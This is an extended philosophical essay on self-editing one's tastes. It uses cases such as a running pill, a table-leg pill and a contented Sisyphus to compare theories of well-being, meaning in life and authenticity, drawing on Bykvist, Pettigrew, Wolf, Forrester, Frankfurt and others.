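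Heathwood says his arguments apply to any theory on which Faith has more reason to become an astronaut. They don't seem to apply to Yu's theory, because it allows people to do whatever would make them best off, including taking Drug C. Heathwood could agree with Yu that an ordinary person in Faith's position should refuse the pill, and insist only that she would have no reason to refuse it if the two lives were equally good for her.

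### When each choice makes the other look better

Faith will be happy with whatever she chooses, but Bykvist describes a person who will prefer whichever option he rejects. If he marries, he will become a perfectionist about marriage, find that his own falls short and wish he were single. If he stays single, he will be less demanding and wish he were married.

When a choice would change a person's tastes, she can end up regretting whichever option she takes. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. The novel would meet her present literary standards, but writing it would raise them, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Similarly, an amateur pianist who gave herself a more refined ear might no longer be able to bear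 her own playing.

Bykvist represents such cases with a grid. A positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that they are against it, and zero that they are indifferent. With his numbers, the marriage case looks like this:

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If he marries | −2 | 0 |
| If he stays single | 8 | 6 |

In each row, the life he isn't leading gets the higher number. Like Heathwood in the case of the eccentric billionaire, Bykvist judges each life by the attitude the person would have while leading it. These attitudes are −2 for marriage and 6 for single life, so it would be better for him to stay single. He would think he might have been happier married, but he would like his single life, whereas he would dislike married life. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) applies the same idea to what a person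 prudentially ought to do, and holds that how someone would have felt about a life they never lead is irrelevant.

This means rejecting the seemingly obvious principle that one life is better for a person than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led. Suppose someone who led life A would rate it at 0, meaning they were indifferent to it, and would rate life B at −2. If they led B, they would rate it at 6 and A at 8. They would prefer A in either case, but Bykvist concludes that B is better for them because they would be quite pleased with B if they led it, and only indifferent to A if they led that.

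The 6 measures the attitude that a person leading B has to their life as a whole, including any regret about not having A. Subtracting something for that regret would therefore count it twice.

If we apply Bykvist's method to self-edited tastes, only the person living the edited life can judge it. Faith's two lives are then equally good. The woman who hates running would do well to take the running pill. The table-leg pill would be just as good if she would like the resulting life as much, because her present disgust at the thought of spending her life at a lathe wouldn't count.

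But Bykvist's model is too simple to establish this. He assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout a given life, and he says that the model doesn't deal with conflicts between attitudes at different times or with the creation of new desires. It therefore doesn't fit a woman who takes a pill at forty, after a life with other tastes. He also assumes that all the desires in the model are suitably rational and autonomous, which a critic of the table-leg pill may well deny.

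### Averaging past, present and future selves

Giving all the authority to either self has a drawback. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, acquire a banker's tastes and become a successful banker. Paul rates lives from 0 for the worst he can imagine to 1 for the best, by his own standards at the time. As an artist, he rates his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. After the change, he would rate the banker's life 1.

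If we judge each life by the tastes Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker is an improvement, from 0.8 to 1. But then we ignore his wish to remain someone who cares about art. If we judge both lives by his present tastes, he should remain an artist. But if he became a banker anyway, we would have to say that his life was going badly by standards he no longer accepted, and that he would benefit from changing back even though he didn't want to.

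Voorhoeve thinks the difficulty arises only when people change their minds about which preferences it is good to have. His example is a hedonist who prefers fish now but will prefer steak by her birthday. She has always wanted whichever dinner would give her more pleasure, so her present and future selves agree that she should have the steak. If the woman who hates running thought of all her tastes this way, she could take the table-leg pill without conflict between her selves.

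Another suggestion is to ask which preferences a person would prefer to have. Pettigrew (2021) objects in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that these second-order preferences often change too. Someone without children may prefer to go on caring most about friends and charity work, but after adopting a child they may prefer to have a parent's priorities. This problem doesn't arise with the running pill, because the woman wants to want to run before she takes it and presumably still will afterward.

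Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group of selves who exist at different times. Whichever self is making a decision should act for the whole group, using a weighted average of how much each self values the outcome. If the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, the value of an option is:

*a* × (past self's rating) + *b* × (present self's rating) + *c* × (future self's rating)

The future self in this formula is the one who would exist if the person chose that option. When an option has several possible outcomes, the person calculates the value of each and weights it by how likely they now think that outcome is.

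Pettigrew averages people's values but not their beliefs. Everyone in a group wants the truth, so no one can complain if the person deciding relies on her own well-informed beliefs. But they could complain if she considered only her own values.

Suppose the woman who hates running gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.5 and her future self 0.4. When she was younger she didn't worry about her health and disliked the idea of altering her mind, so her past self is against both pills. Her present self wants to be healthy and has no interest in table legs. Each pill would give her a future self who was delighted with the result, and without a pill she would have an unfit future self who still hated running. Her selves might rate the options like this:

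| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running pill | 2 | 6 | 9 | 6.8 |
| Table-leg pill | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4.2 |
| No pill | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |

The running pill scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.8, so she should take it. If it had only a 50% chance of working and otherwise left her as she was, it would score 5.2, halfway between 6.8 and 3.6, and would still be the best option. The result depends little on the exact weights, because her present and future selves both favour the running pill. Refusing both pills could score higher only if her past self had more than half the total weight.

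The result for the table-leg pill depends more on the weights. With these ratings, it beats taking no pill only if her future self has more than a third of the weight. If she gave all the weight to her present self, the table-leg pill would score 1, compared with 4 for no pill. If she gave it all to her future self, as Bykvist's method in effect does, the table-leg pill would score 9, the same as the running pill. She therefore can't use the weighted scores to decide whether to take the table-leg pill until she has decided how much her future self matters. Pettigrew treats this as a separate problem, which he discusses in the second part of his book.

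Averaging also allows a strong enough pill to win. If the woman reduces her future self's weight to 0.2, the table-leg pill loses by 2.6 to 3.8. But a stronger version would win again if it made her future self rate the resulting life above 15. Voorhoeve's scale would prevent this, because no self can rate a life above 1. On that scale, Paul should become a banker only if his future self has more than about 71% of the weight. But the scale would also give the same rating to someone mildly pleased with the best life they could imagine and someone overjoyed with theirs.

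Pettigrew's method also has a more technical problem. He concedes that it can rank the same options differently depending on how finely we describe their outcomes. His solution is to describe them in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves would care about. To evaluate the table-leg pill, the woman would therefore have to consider things like the grain of the wood, which will matter to her only if she takes the pill.

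Voorhoeve doubts that any compromise between a person's selves will work. Suppose Paul has an artist's tastes for thirty years and then a banker's for ten, and we weight each set of tastes by how long he has it. Evening classes in art appreciation would then benefit him as a banker, even though he saw no value in them. Pettigrew could give past selves less weight, but as long as they have some, similar cases will arise.

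Voorhoeve suggests measuring well-being by a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise, instead of by preferences. The list would include health, leisure, job satisfaction and success in one's main endeavours, as well as conditions that help people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. The running pill would do well on this list, since it would improve the woman's health and give her a taste she wants. But the table-leg pill might do better than expected, because someone who loved making table legs could have job satisfaction and a great deal of success.

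## Must the activity be worth enjoying?

Voorhoeve's list of goods includes success in a person's main endeavours, regardless of what those endeavours are worth. Many people who dislike the table-leg pill would object that nobody needs the legs. But the woman would love making them, so it isn't obvious why their uselessness should matter to her.

Philosophers have mostly approached this question through Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a stone up a hill for ever, though it rolled back down each time. They have usually asked whether his life could be meaningful, rather than whether it could go well for him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised 2026), most analytic philosophers think that meaning is good for its own sake, comes in degrees and is distinct from happiness. Someone could gain meaning at the expense of her own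 well-being, as Mother Teresa did in the popular picture of her. Van Gogh's life may even have become more meaningful after he died, when nothing could benefit him. A few philosophers think that meaning is a matter of well-being. If the majority are right, a pill that changed someone's tastes could improve her life without making it more meaningful.

### Taylor's two views of Sisyphus

Richard Taylor, in *The Meaning of Life* (1970), argues that Sisyphus's existence is meaningless because nothing comes of his work. The difficulty of the work isn't the reason, since carrying a pebble up the hill for ever would be just as pointless. If the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, his work would have a point.

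Taylor then changes Sisyphus instead of what happens to the stones. In an afterthought both perverse and merciful, the gods put a substance in his veins that gives him a compulsive urge to roll stones. As soon as he gets one to the top, he is restless to start again. The stones still don't become a temple, but he now has exactly what he wants and is guaranteed never to run out of it. Peer's life at the lathe is much the same, except that Peer chose to have an exoself, while Sisyphus had no say in what was done to him.

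At first Taylor says that the substance has added no meaning, because the same things happen as before. He reconsiders after thinking more about the temple. He imagines that Sisyphus hates the work but longs to see the temple built, and finishes it after ages of toil. Sisyphus would then have nothing to do for eternity except look at it, which Taylor thinks would be a hell of boredom.

From a distance, people's lives look like Sisyphus's climbs, since they work to raise children who will do the same, and almost everything they build decays. Yet the family who built a farmhouse that is now a ruin did not feel that their work was pointless, because they wanted to do it. Similarly, it would not be kind to put a migrating bird in a comfortable cage. Taylor concludes that the meaning of life comes from within, from the will to do what one is doing, and that the strange meaning Sisyphus got from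 the gods may be the kind people have been looking for.

Sisyphus is bored because he has finished, even though the temple was worth building. His boredom shows that a worthwhile result isn't enough for someone who has nothing left to do, but it doesn't show that wanting to do something is enough by itself. If he loved building and always had another temple to start, he would want to do the work and it would also be worth doing.

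The urge that Taylor describes may not be enjoyable. A compulsion that eases only briefly sounds more like punding, the aimless sorting and dismantling that some patients with Parkinson's disease feel driven to do. If stone-rolling doesn't truly appeal to Sisyphus, he gains nothing from it on Heathwood's version of desire theory. Later philosophers usually avoid this problem by assuming that he loves it.

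Another worry is that a desire produced by a drug can't give anyone's life meaning. Moncavo (2020), in *Do desejo à criatividade*, replies on Taylor's behalf that nobody reasoned their way into wanting to live, either. People find that urge in themselves, and most don't think of themselves as its victims. This reply is good but limited. If something is wrong with the contented Sisyphus's life, the cause of his desire is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and we should also examine the stone-rolling itself.

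Taylor eventually did. Moncavo dates the change to a 1981 article and finds the fullest statement of the new view in one from 1987. In 1999 Taylor wrote a short version, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He says there that if a drug made Sisyphus enjoy his task, that "would add no meaning to his living". It would only make him content with a meaningless existence, as Taylor thinks most people are.

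Taylor now rebuilds the temple example in stages. If Sisyphus hauls stones for a temple he knows nothing about, he is no better than an ox. If he can watch it go up, he is a slave who knows what he is working on. Taylor calls his life meaningful only if he designs the temple himself and it is truly beautiful. Satisfaction doesn't settle whether a life is meaningful, because a man might be deeply satisfied after spending his life winding an enormous ball of string, which has no real worth.

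By this test, Peer's theorems gave his life some meaning, and his comic operas may have too if they were any good, but the table legs probably gave it none. The running pill adds no meaning to the woman's life either, since running round the park three times a week isn't creative. But the pill would obviously still be good for her. So Taylor's later view could be right about meaning and still be a poor guide to which tastes a person would benefit from acquiring.

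It is probably also too narrow about meaning. He names painters, composers, poets, philosophers and writers as the people who redeem humanity. A man who spends ten years looking after his disabled wife creates nothing in this sense, but few people would call those years meaningless.

### Loving what is worth loving

Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, gives a less restrictive account. For her, meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must love something worthy of love and act on that love, such as by creating, protecting or promoting its object. The devoted husband meets these conditions, and someone who loves philosophy or basketball can too, but someone who happily smokes cannabis all day or lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand does not.

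The love and the worth also have to be connected. Suppose Sisyphus's stone-rolling happens to scare off vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby town. If he doesn't care about the town, Wolf doesn't see how this makes his life more meaningful. She makes a similar point about assembly-line workers who know their work is valuable but can't take pride in it.

Wolf's account therefore gives people a reason to edit some of their tastes. A nurse who knew her work was valuable but had stopped caring about it would lack something that a pill might restore. She would have a stronger case for editing than the woman who hates running, because few people would deny that nursing is worthy of love.

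Wolf can think of only two ways a drug might make stone-rolling fulfilling for Sisyphus. It might delude him into seeing something in the task that isn't there, or it might dull his mind so that he no longer notices how futile the task is or can't imagine anything better. She prefers the first explanation because she thinks finding something fulfilling includes seeing it as good. Eating a ripe peach can be intensely pleasant without being fulfilling.

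Either way, Sisyphus is worse off in one respect than he was before. This is a claim about his well-being as well as about meaning. Wolf allows that he may be better off on balance, since he has to roll the stone whatever he feels about it. But those who agree with Mill that it is better to be an unsatisfied human than a satisfied pig may think he is worse off overall.

Peer doesn't fit either description well. He is too clever to have a dulled mind, and he remembers enough group theory to know what else he could be doing. He isn't obviously deluded, because the wood really does have an interesting grain and he doesn't claim that the world needs his table legs. Wolf could say that he must be overrating the table legs if he finds making them so fulfilling, or else that he merely enjoys it a great deal. But if he merely enjoys it, the edit has given him a long life of intense pleasure without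 any mistake, and her reason for thinking that such an edit harms a person no longer applies.

She starts from human psychology to explain why worth should matter to anyone. People tend to look at their lives from outside and want to think well of what they see. They also want not to be alone, and doing something of independent value connects them, at least in imagination, with others who could appreciate it. Merely feeling that their lives have such value wouldn't satisfy these desires, just as feeling that they have company wouldn't stop them being alone.

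That is persuasive for people who have the interest, which Wolf thinks is widespread but not universal. Self-editing makes the exceptions more important, because a person could remove the interest. Kate's scorn doesn't seem to trouble Peer. If he no longer cares whether anyone else could admire what he does, Wolf needs another reason to say his life lacks something he should want.

Some philosophers still defend a view like Taylor's first one. Parmer (2021), in *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled*, denies that the fulfilled Sisyphus's activity is pointless. For Parmer, being fulfilled by something means caring about it and acting on that care, which is different from feeling fulfilled. A person's life becomes meaningful for her as she tries to do well by something in a way that requires her to care about it more deeply or in more ways, or to do more for it. The thing doesn't need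 to have objective value.

Parmer's main example is Sophie, who takes up philosophy after finding Nietzsche and Kierkegaard thrilling. Years later, after much archival work and a lot of reading in Kant and Hegel, she finds she no longer cares about it. She decides to persist because it mattered to her so much for so long. Parmer thinks Sophie's life is more meaningful for her than if she had given up, even if a truck kills her before her love of philosophy returns.

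A pill that restored this love would serve a commitment Sophie already has. But a pill that gave Sisyphus the strongest possible love of stone-rolling might leave him with no way to become more fulfilled, especially if he already spends every waking hour on it. Peer would do better if he were still learning about wood. Even on this view, an edit could make a life less meaningful by giving someone a passion that has no room to grow.

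### How people judge happy, pointless lives

Philosophers often settle these disagreements by asking which life their readers would choose. *Wielenberg on the Meaning of Life (Part 2)* (2010) describes Erik Wielenberg's example against Taylor's first view, in which one person is wholly absorbed in playing music and another gets just as much satisfaction from eating faeces. Wielenberg thinks anyone would be a fool not to choose the musician's life. One reader replied that they would choose it because they already like music better. This bias could affect anyone asked to imagine a taste they don't have, including people judging the table-leg pill.

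Experiments can avoid part of the problem by asking people to assess someone else's life instead of choosing their own. *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2021) reports six such experiments with 2,539 participants in total. In the first two, a person's life seemed more meaningful to participants if the person felt interested, engaged and fulfilled. Objective facts, such as the person's effects on other people, also made the life seem more meaningful, independently of those feelings.

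The next two experiments come closest to the case of the contented Sisyphus. Participants thought that positive feelings made a life more meaningful even when they came from a senseless activity, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In the last two experiments, the activities were morally bad, and participants did not regard these lives as meaningful even when the people leading them felt fulfilled.

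So ordinary judgments don't match either of Taylor's views. Objective facts made a difference, which goes against the first, and contentment added some meaning even to a senseless task, which goes against the second. Wolf's view is closer, but she denies that loving a worthless activity makes a life meaningful, whereas these participants thought it gave the dictionary-copier's life some meaning.

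The results matter more for Wolf than for many philosophers because, like Aristotle, she starts from what most people, or the wise, already believe. She counts it in favour of her view that it makes sense of those beliefs. She could reply that people are reluctant to say harsh things about how others live, which is why she uses Sisyphus and not a real hobbyist. Also, Prinzing and colleagues studied judgments about meaning, not about what is good for a person. Someone could rate the dictionary-copier's life as fairly meaningless and still think it very pleasant.

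Fuhrer and Cova tested Wolf's ideas more directly in *What makes a life meaningful?* (2022). In their first study, participants thought people had more meaningful lives if they were successful, competent and engaged in valuable and important goals. In the second, participants' judgments also depended on how the parts of a life were ordered and whether they formed a coherent whole. That would count against Peer even during his years of group theory, because his exoself chooses each pursuit at random and what he learns from one doesn't have to lead to the next.

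### The man who counts grass

The equivalent of Sisyphus in debates about well-being is a man John Rawls imagined in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thought we would be surprised to meet him and would look for another explanation, such as a neurosis. But on Rawls's theory, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose after careful and well-informed reflection. Rawls therefore accepted that if this man's plan centres on counting grass, then counting grass is good for him.

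Suppose someone offers a man who loves counting grass a pill that would make him love mathematics exactly as much instead. He is already good at mathematics, and people already pay him for his results. Most of us would think he would be better off taking the pill. A simple desire theory can't explain why, because he would have one satisfied desire of the same strength either way.

*The Elements of Well-Being* groups him with a person who wants a saucer of mud and another who wants to turn on as many radios as possible. Intuitively, people who want such things for their own sake gain nothing good from getting them. They might enjoy believing they had succeeded, and that enjoyment could benefit them, but the mud itself would not.

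In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner tries to answer this objection without giving up desire theory. He argues that an odd desire is relevant to a person's well-being if they can describe its object in a way that makes clear to others what attracts them. The grass-counter might talk about patterns and the calm of an orderly task. Eden Lin replies that being attracted to the object should be enough, and that being able to explain the attraction adds nothing. Lin's reply seems right for self-edited tastes. Peer can talk eloquently about grain and texture, but any competent exoself could give a carpenter things to say about wood, and it is hard to see how that alone would make carpentry better for him.

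Hybrid theorists can say that counting grass isn't worth wanting. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes two attractions of their approach: it rules out defective desires, and it doesn't imply that people benefit from things that don't interest them. But subjectivists think that nothing is worth wanting independently of what people want, so they can fairly ask why mathematics is worth wanting and counting grass isn't.

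No simple criterion determines which activities are worth enjoying. Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, because useful things must serve something worth having, and plenty of worthwhile mathematics has no use. If difficulty were enough, copying out *War and Peace* would qualify, and if complexity were enough, so would counting the blades of grass on lawns with complicated enough shapes. Wolf notes that her examples of unworthy projects tend to be useless, or so mechanical that they would bore a normal person of moderate intelligence, but she calls her answers tentative and offers no theory of objective value. She would still have to explain why basketball qualifies and solving sudoku puzzles does not.

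The distinction between activities that are worth enjoying and those that aren't could still be meaningful. People can tell good arguments from bad ones without a theory that covers every case, and parents try to give their children some tastes rather than others. But people are much more confident about some comparisons than others. Almost everyone would rank mathematics above counting blades of grass, while people would probably disagree about how to rank running and woodturning.

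### Wanting whatever happens

An extreme kind of change to one's own desires makes it harder to do without some standard of worth. Paul Forrester's *The Desire Machine* (2024) describes a device that leaves the world as it is and makes people want whatever happens, the reverse of Nozick's experience machine.

A person who comes out of the machine is delighted with everything and has no frustrated desires, so hedonists and desire theorists both have to recommend it. But she also has no reason to change anything, so she stops trying and sinks into lethargy. Forrester thinks this clearly would not be good for her.

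A desire theorist might try to rule out the desire machine by requiring a person's desires to be coherent. For example, people shouldn't want two incompatible things, and they should want the means to their ends and want what they want to want. On this view, a change of desire is rational if it removes conflicts like these. The running pill meets this standard because the woman wants to want to run but doesn't yet want to run. The desire machine doesn't, because the new desires would not develop from ones the person already has.

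Forrester has three objections to this proposal. One is that as people make their beliefs more coherent, observation keeps supplying new information that ties those beliefs to the world, but it is unclear what would do this for desires. Dale Dorsey has suggested that people's judgments of a life after living it could. But anyone who had been through the desire machine would judge that life excellent, and in any case each person has only one life to judge.

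Coherence also gives the wrong results in other cases. Someone with no desires is coherent, but we would think it better for them to have some. Stalin's wish to send his enemies to Siberia was coherent with the rest of what he wanted. An adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of the ones they had at five, yet growing up isn't irrational. A defender could say that growing up happens in small steps, each of which makes sense given the last. That may well be true, but a slow enough desire machine could work in small steps too.

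Forrester's last objection is that coherence could at most explain why a person shouldn't enter the machine. It wouldn't explain why her life afterwards is worse for her, because more of her desires would still be satisfied. Someone could accept this if they separate prudential reasons from well-being, as Dorsey does. But Forrester thinks the life itself is worse, and wants a theory that implies that it is.

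### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

Forrester's solution is to make the benefit of satisfying a desire depend on how fitting the desire is. He holds that to desire something is to represent it as good, so a desire is more fitting the more desirable its object is. On this view, a person's well-being is the sum of their satisfied desires, each weighted by its fit.

Suppose a mathematician could take the substance that the gods gave Sisyphus. It would replace a desire to do mathematics, with a strength of 6, by a desire to roll stones, with a strength of 12. They would satisfy either desire completely. If we measure fit from 0 to 1, and give mathematics 0.9 and stone-rolling 0.2, the totals are:

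- mathematics: 6 × 0.9 = 5.4
- stone-rolling: 12 × 0.2 = 2.4

On a simple desire theory, the edit makes the life better, with a score of 12 compared with 6 without it. On the weighted theory, the edit makes the life worse, and would improve it only if the fit of stone-rolling were above 5.4 ÷ 12 = 0.45. A desire theorist who also counts erased desires would subtract the lost 5.4 from the weighted total with the edit, lowering it from 2.4 to −3.

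As with Pettigrew's averages, a strong enough drug can still make the edit worthwhile. If the fit of stone-rolling stays at 0.2, the craving must have a strength above 27. Forrester could reply, in the spirit of Kahane, that such a strong craving for a stone is less fitting because it is out of proportion to its object. But then fit would depend on the strength of the craving, so it couldn't be a fixed number for each activity.

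Simple addition is also a problem in the case the theory was meant to solve. Suppose a woman has 20 satisfied desires, each with a strength of 5 and a fit of 0.8, for a total of 80. She enters the desire machine and comes to want 10,000 things that are happening anyway. Even with a strength of only 1 each and an average fit of 0.1, these new desires total 1,000. Forrester says it is clear that the machine would not raise her well-being once we adjust for fit, but as long as every weight is positive, enough weak, poorly fitting desires will outweigh a few strong, well-fitting ones.

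He points out that she will want all the injustice in the world, so he could give some desires a negative weight. Her well-being would then depend on whether the world contained more good than bad, and in a nice enough world she should enter the machine. It would be better to count only desires about her own life, as Parfit's example of the stranger on the train suggests. Her own life would contain much less worth wanting, since she no longer attempts anything.

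The fit is the most important number in all these sums, and the arithmetic doesn't determine its value. Someone who already thinks stone-rolling is worthless will set the fit at 0.2 and conclude that the edit is a mistake. An enthusiast who sets it at 0.5 will conclude that the edit is a benefit, by 6 to 5.4. The weighted theory makes it clear that they disagree about the fit, but it can't resolve their disagreement.

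Forrester says the standard needn't be the same for everyone. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him to want it. This makes the theory easier to accept, because it doesn't require running to be equally desirable for all people. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, whom Parmer quotes, makes a similar point about meaning. She says looking after a goldfish or two could give meaning to the life of a child with a severe mental disability, though an adult without such a disability would need a much bigger project.

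But if what suits someone depends on what they are like, a thorough enough edit could change what suits them. A drug that dulled Sisyphus's mind, as in Wolf's second explanation, might make stone-rolling as suitable for him as goldfish are for the child. The weighted total could then favour the edit even though it had made him less capable. To avoid this, Forrester could judge the fit by what Sisyphus was like before the edit, but then the altered Sisyphus, however happy, would be judged by the standards of someone who no longer exists. Forrester could instead count the loss of intelligence as a harm in its own right, but he would then have to add something other than satisfied desires to his theory.

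The running pill and the table-leg pill change only what the woman loves and leave her mind as capable as it was, so this problem doesn't arise for them. If loving an activity could make it more fitting for her to love, any successful change to her tastes would justify itself, and the theory would be no stricter than the simple desire theory it was meant to replace. The fit must therefore depend on other facts about her, such as her talents, her health and the people around her. On those facts running has a clear advantage, unless she has a strong talent for woodturning.

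## Is the new taste one's own?

Suppose the running pill works and running suits the woman's health and talents. She might still wonder whether the love of running is really hers, since it came from a pill. Philosophers discuss this worry in terms of authenticity, and also in terms of autonomy, which means governing one's life by motives one has endorsed or could endorse on reflection. Both depend on what makes a motive a person's own. Some philosophers say she must endorse the motive, others that she must have acquired it in the right way, and others that it must fit the person she already was.

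To a hedonist, whether a new taste is one's own matters only if the person feels alienated from it, which is unpleasant. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, suggest that authenticity may also be good for a person in itself. They cite John Stuart Mill, who thought a sensible person's way of living was best simply "because it is his own mode". If that is right, a delightful new taste could still be bad for a person in one respect if it is not their own.

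### Endorsing a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants some other desire to move him, so when he gives in, he feels moved by a force other than himself. The other is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Only the second addict has made the craving his own, because he has a second-order desire to be moved by it.

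On this account the running pill makes the woman more autonomous. She already wants to be moved by a desire to run, and her dislike of running is like the first addict's craving, a motive she disowns. The pill removes that dislike and gives her the desire she wants.

Peer is harder to classify. He defends his carpentry but is content to let his exoself replace it, whereas Frankfurt's second addict would fight to keep his craving. Voorhoeve argues that to be committed to something, such as art or a friend, is partly to want to go on caring about it. By that standard, Peer is enthusiastic about table legs but not committed to them. He endorses instead the scheme that keeps him enthusiastic.

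The hardest problem for Frankfurt's account is that an edit to someone's tastes can also make them approve of the new taste. The table-leg pill could make the woman love making table legs and also make her glad that she loves it. Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) imagines that you could change all your tastes overnight by snapping your fingers. Your friends' tastes would change to match, and you would approve of your new preferences. The essay still rejects the change, and concludes that approving of a preference can't be what makes it one's own.

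Frankfurt can explain why people refuse the switch, because they decide beforehand, when they still endorse their old tastes. But he can't explain why anything would be wrong afterwards. In *Prudence* (1980), Phillip Bricker describes a pill that turns a man into the willing slave of a wicked master. His life is miserable even by his own standards, but the pill also makes him prefer whatever happens to anything that might have happened. He would therefore choose his slavery over every alternative, and few people would call that choice his own.

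Adding a third level of desires doesn't help, because a pill could install those too. Frankfurt later required people to endorse their desires wholeheartedly, but a well-made pill would leave them with no reservations. He accepted this, because he thought that if a person identifies with a motive, it doesn't matter how she came to have it or to identify with it. His view is consistent, but it implies that whoever makes the pill can give her autonomy as well as the taste.

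### How the desire arose

Alfred Mele thinks that whether a value is one's own depends partly on how one acquired it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes Ann, a philosopher who has made herself extremely hard-working, and Beth, an equally gifted colleague who cares more about the rest of her life. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, fully endorses her devotion. She now holds the same values as Ann and endorses them just as much, yet Ann's devotion seems to be her own in a way that Beth's is not. Mele argues that this is because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't shed.

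John Christman's version, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), depends on what a person would think of the process that gave her a desire. The desire is autonomous if she didn't resist the process when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must also not result from something that prevents her from reflecting, such as hypnosis.

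The running pill doesn't persuade the woman of anything, so it bypasses her powers of reflection as thoroughly as the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. But she used those powers to decide to take it, and Mele's definition makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves. It makes another for people who already had attitudes that support the new one, as she did. Her new taste also passes Christman's test, because she attended to the process and welcomed it.

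Pugh and colleagues explain how consent could make a change authentic. They think a change is authentic only if the person can make sense of it in light of values she already had. A patient with anorexia might agree to brain stimulation because she wants to lose her desire to be so thin. If it works, she can understand her new attitude as what she hoped for, even if she has no idea how the stimulation produced it.

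Consent makes up fairly well for the taste for running having come from a pill, but it does less for Peer's tastes. He agreed to a scheme that would give him new vocations, but never to making table legs in particular. That agreement still counts for something, since a traveller who sticks a pin in a map has chosen to go wherever it lands. But Peer's consent also has to last for centuries while his mind is repeatedly rewritten. If the exoself ever made him fonder of having an exoself, his present approval of the scheme would itself be a product of the scheme, and only his consent from before that change could justify later ones.

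Consent also doesn't settle how the new taste will work. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) contrasts accounts that look only at the structure or history of a person's motives with accounts that require her to be able to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to her choices. If the pill left the woman unable to see a sprained ankle as a reason to stay at home, the second kind of account would count her as less autonomous, even if she had read the leaflet carefully. But autonomy must require more than this ability, because Beth may respond to reasons as well as Ann does, and the dean has still wronged her.

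### Fitting an existing self

Connie Rosati objects that a person who comes to care about something through hypnosis or brain surgery has been "made to fit" it. On her view, something can be good for a person only if she could care about it under suitable conditions. Almost anyone could come to care about almost anything after enough surgery, so Rosati counts only conditions whose results would matter to the person now, when she is awake, calm and thinking clearly.

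The woman passes this test with the running pill because, before she takes it, she already cares what she would want if running stopped being miserable. She doesn't care what she would want after a pill for table legs, just as most people don't care what they would want under hypnosis. Peer presumably didn't care about table legs during his group theory years either, although he may have cared about whatever the exoself would choose next.

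A related question is how much of the existing self a new taste has to fit. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle, 1999) distinguishes the central concerns that make someone who she is from more peripheral ones. For most people a dislike of running is peripheral, and losing it would change them little. For Peer, love of Kate is probably central, and he has kept it through every change of vocation.

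Pugh and colleagues say that the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together, and that these tend to last because they support one another. A person can still change a great deal. Scrooge gives up being a miser in *A Christmas Carol* because the ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which he already dreaded. Pugh and colleagues compare this kind of change to rebuilding a raft at sea, where a sailor can replace any plank but has to stand on the others while doing it. The woman's concern for her health supports her decision to take the running pill. When Peer moves from group theory to carpentry, almost the only value left to support the change is his wish to be absorbed in something.

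Accounts like these can make too much of whatever a person happens to be like already. Philosophy Talk points out that someone who has slept badly since childhood doesn't regard insomnia as a precious part of herself. The essay then imagines that the finger-snap also changes a person's core self, so that the new tastes fit it perfectly. The only reason left for refusing is "because that's me", which might be a basic truth that needs no explanation or a deep-seated bias. Rosati and Noggle can explain why the new tastes don't suit the old self, but they have more trouble explaining why that should settle the matter, since nobody chose the old self either.

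### Antidepressants and the false self

Philosophers have argued about a real case that the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described in *Listening to Prozac* (1993). Some of his patients became more confident and sociable on Prozac than they had ever been. One of them, Tess, felt low again some months after stopping the drug and told him that she was not herself.

Carl Elliott wrote that it would worry him if Prozac changed his personality, even for the better, because the new personality wouldn't be his. In *Pursued by Happiness and Beaten Senseless* (2000), he raises a different concern with the example of an accountant in an Illinois suburb who looks at his house and lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. The accountant may be right to feel alienated, and a drug that cheered him up would hide what is wrong with his life.

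David DeGrazia replied in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that people can create themselves with drugs as well as by other means. He describes Marina, who isn't clinically ill but wants to be more outgoing and decisive, and less prone to obsessing. If she takes Prozac for that reason, she is changing herself according to her own values, and her new personality is hers because she made it. As Pugh and colleagues summarise his view, such a project must be honest as well as autonomous. It is autonomous if the person chooses it because she prefers it, identifies with that preference, and doesn't identify with it mainly because of influences she would find alienating if she thought about them carefully.

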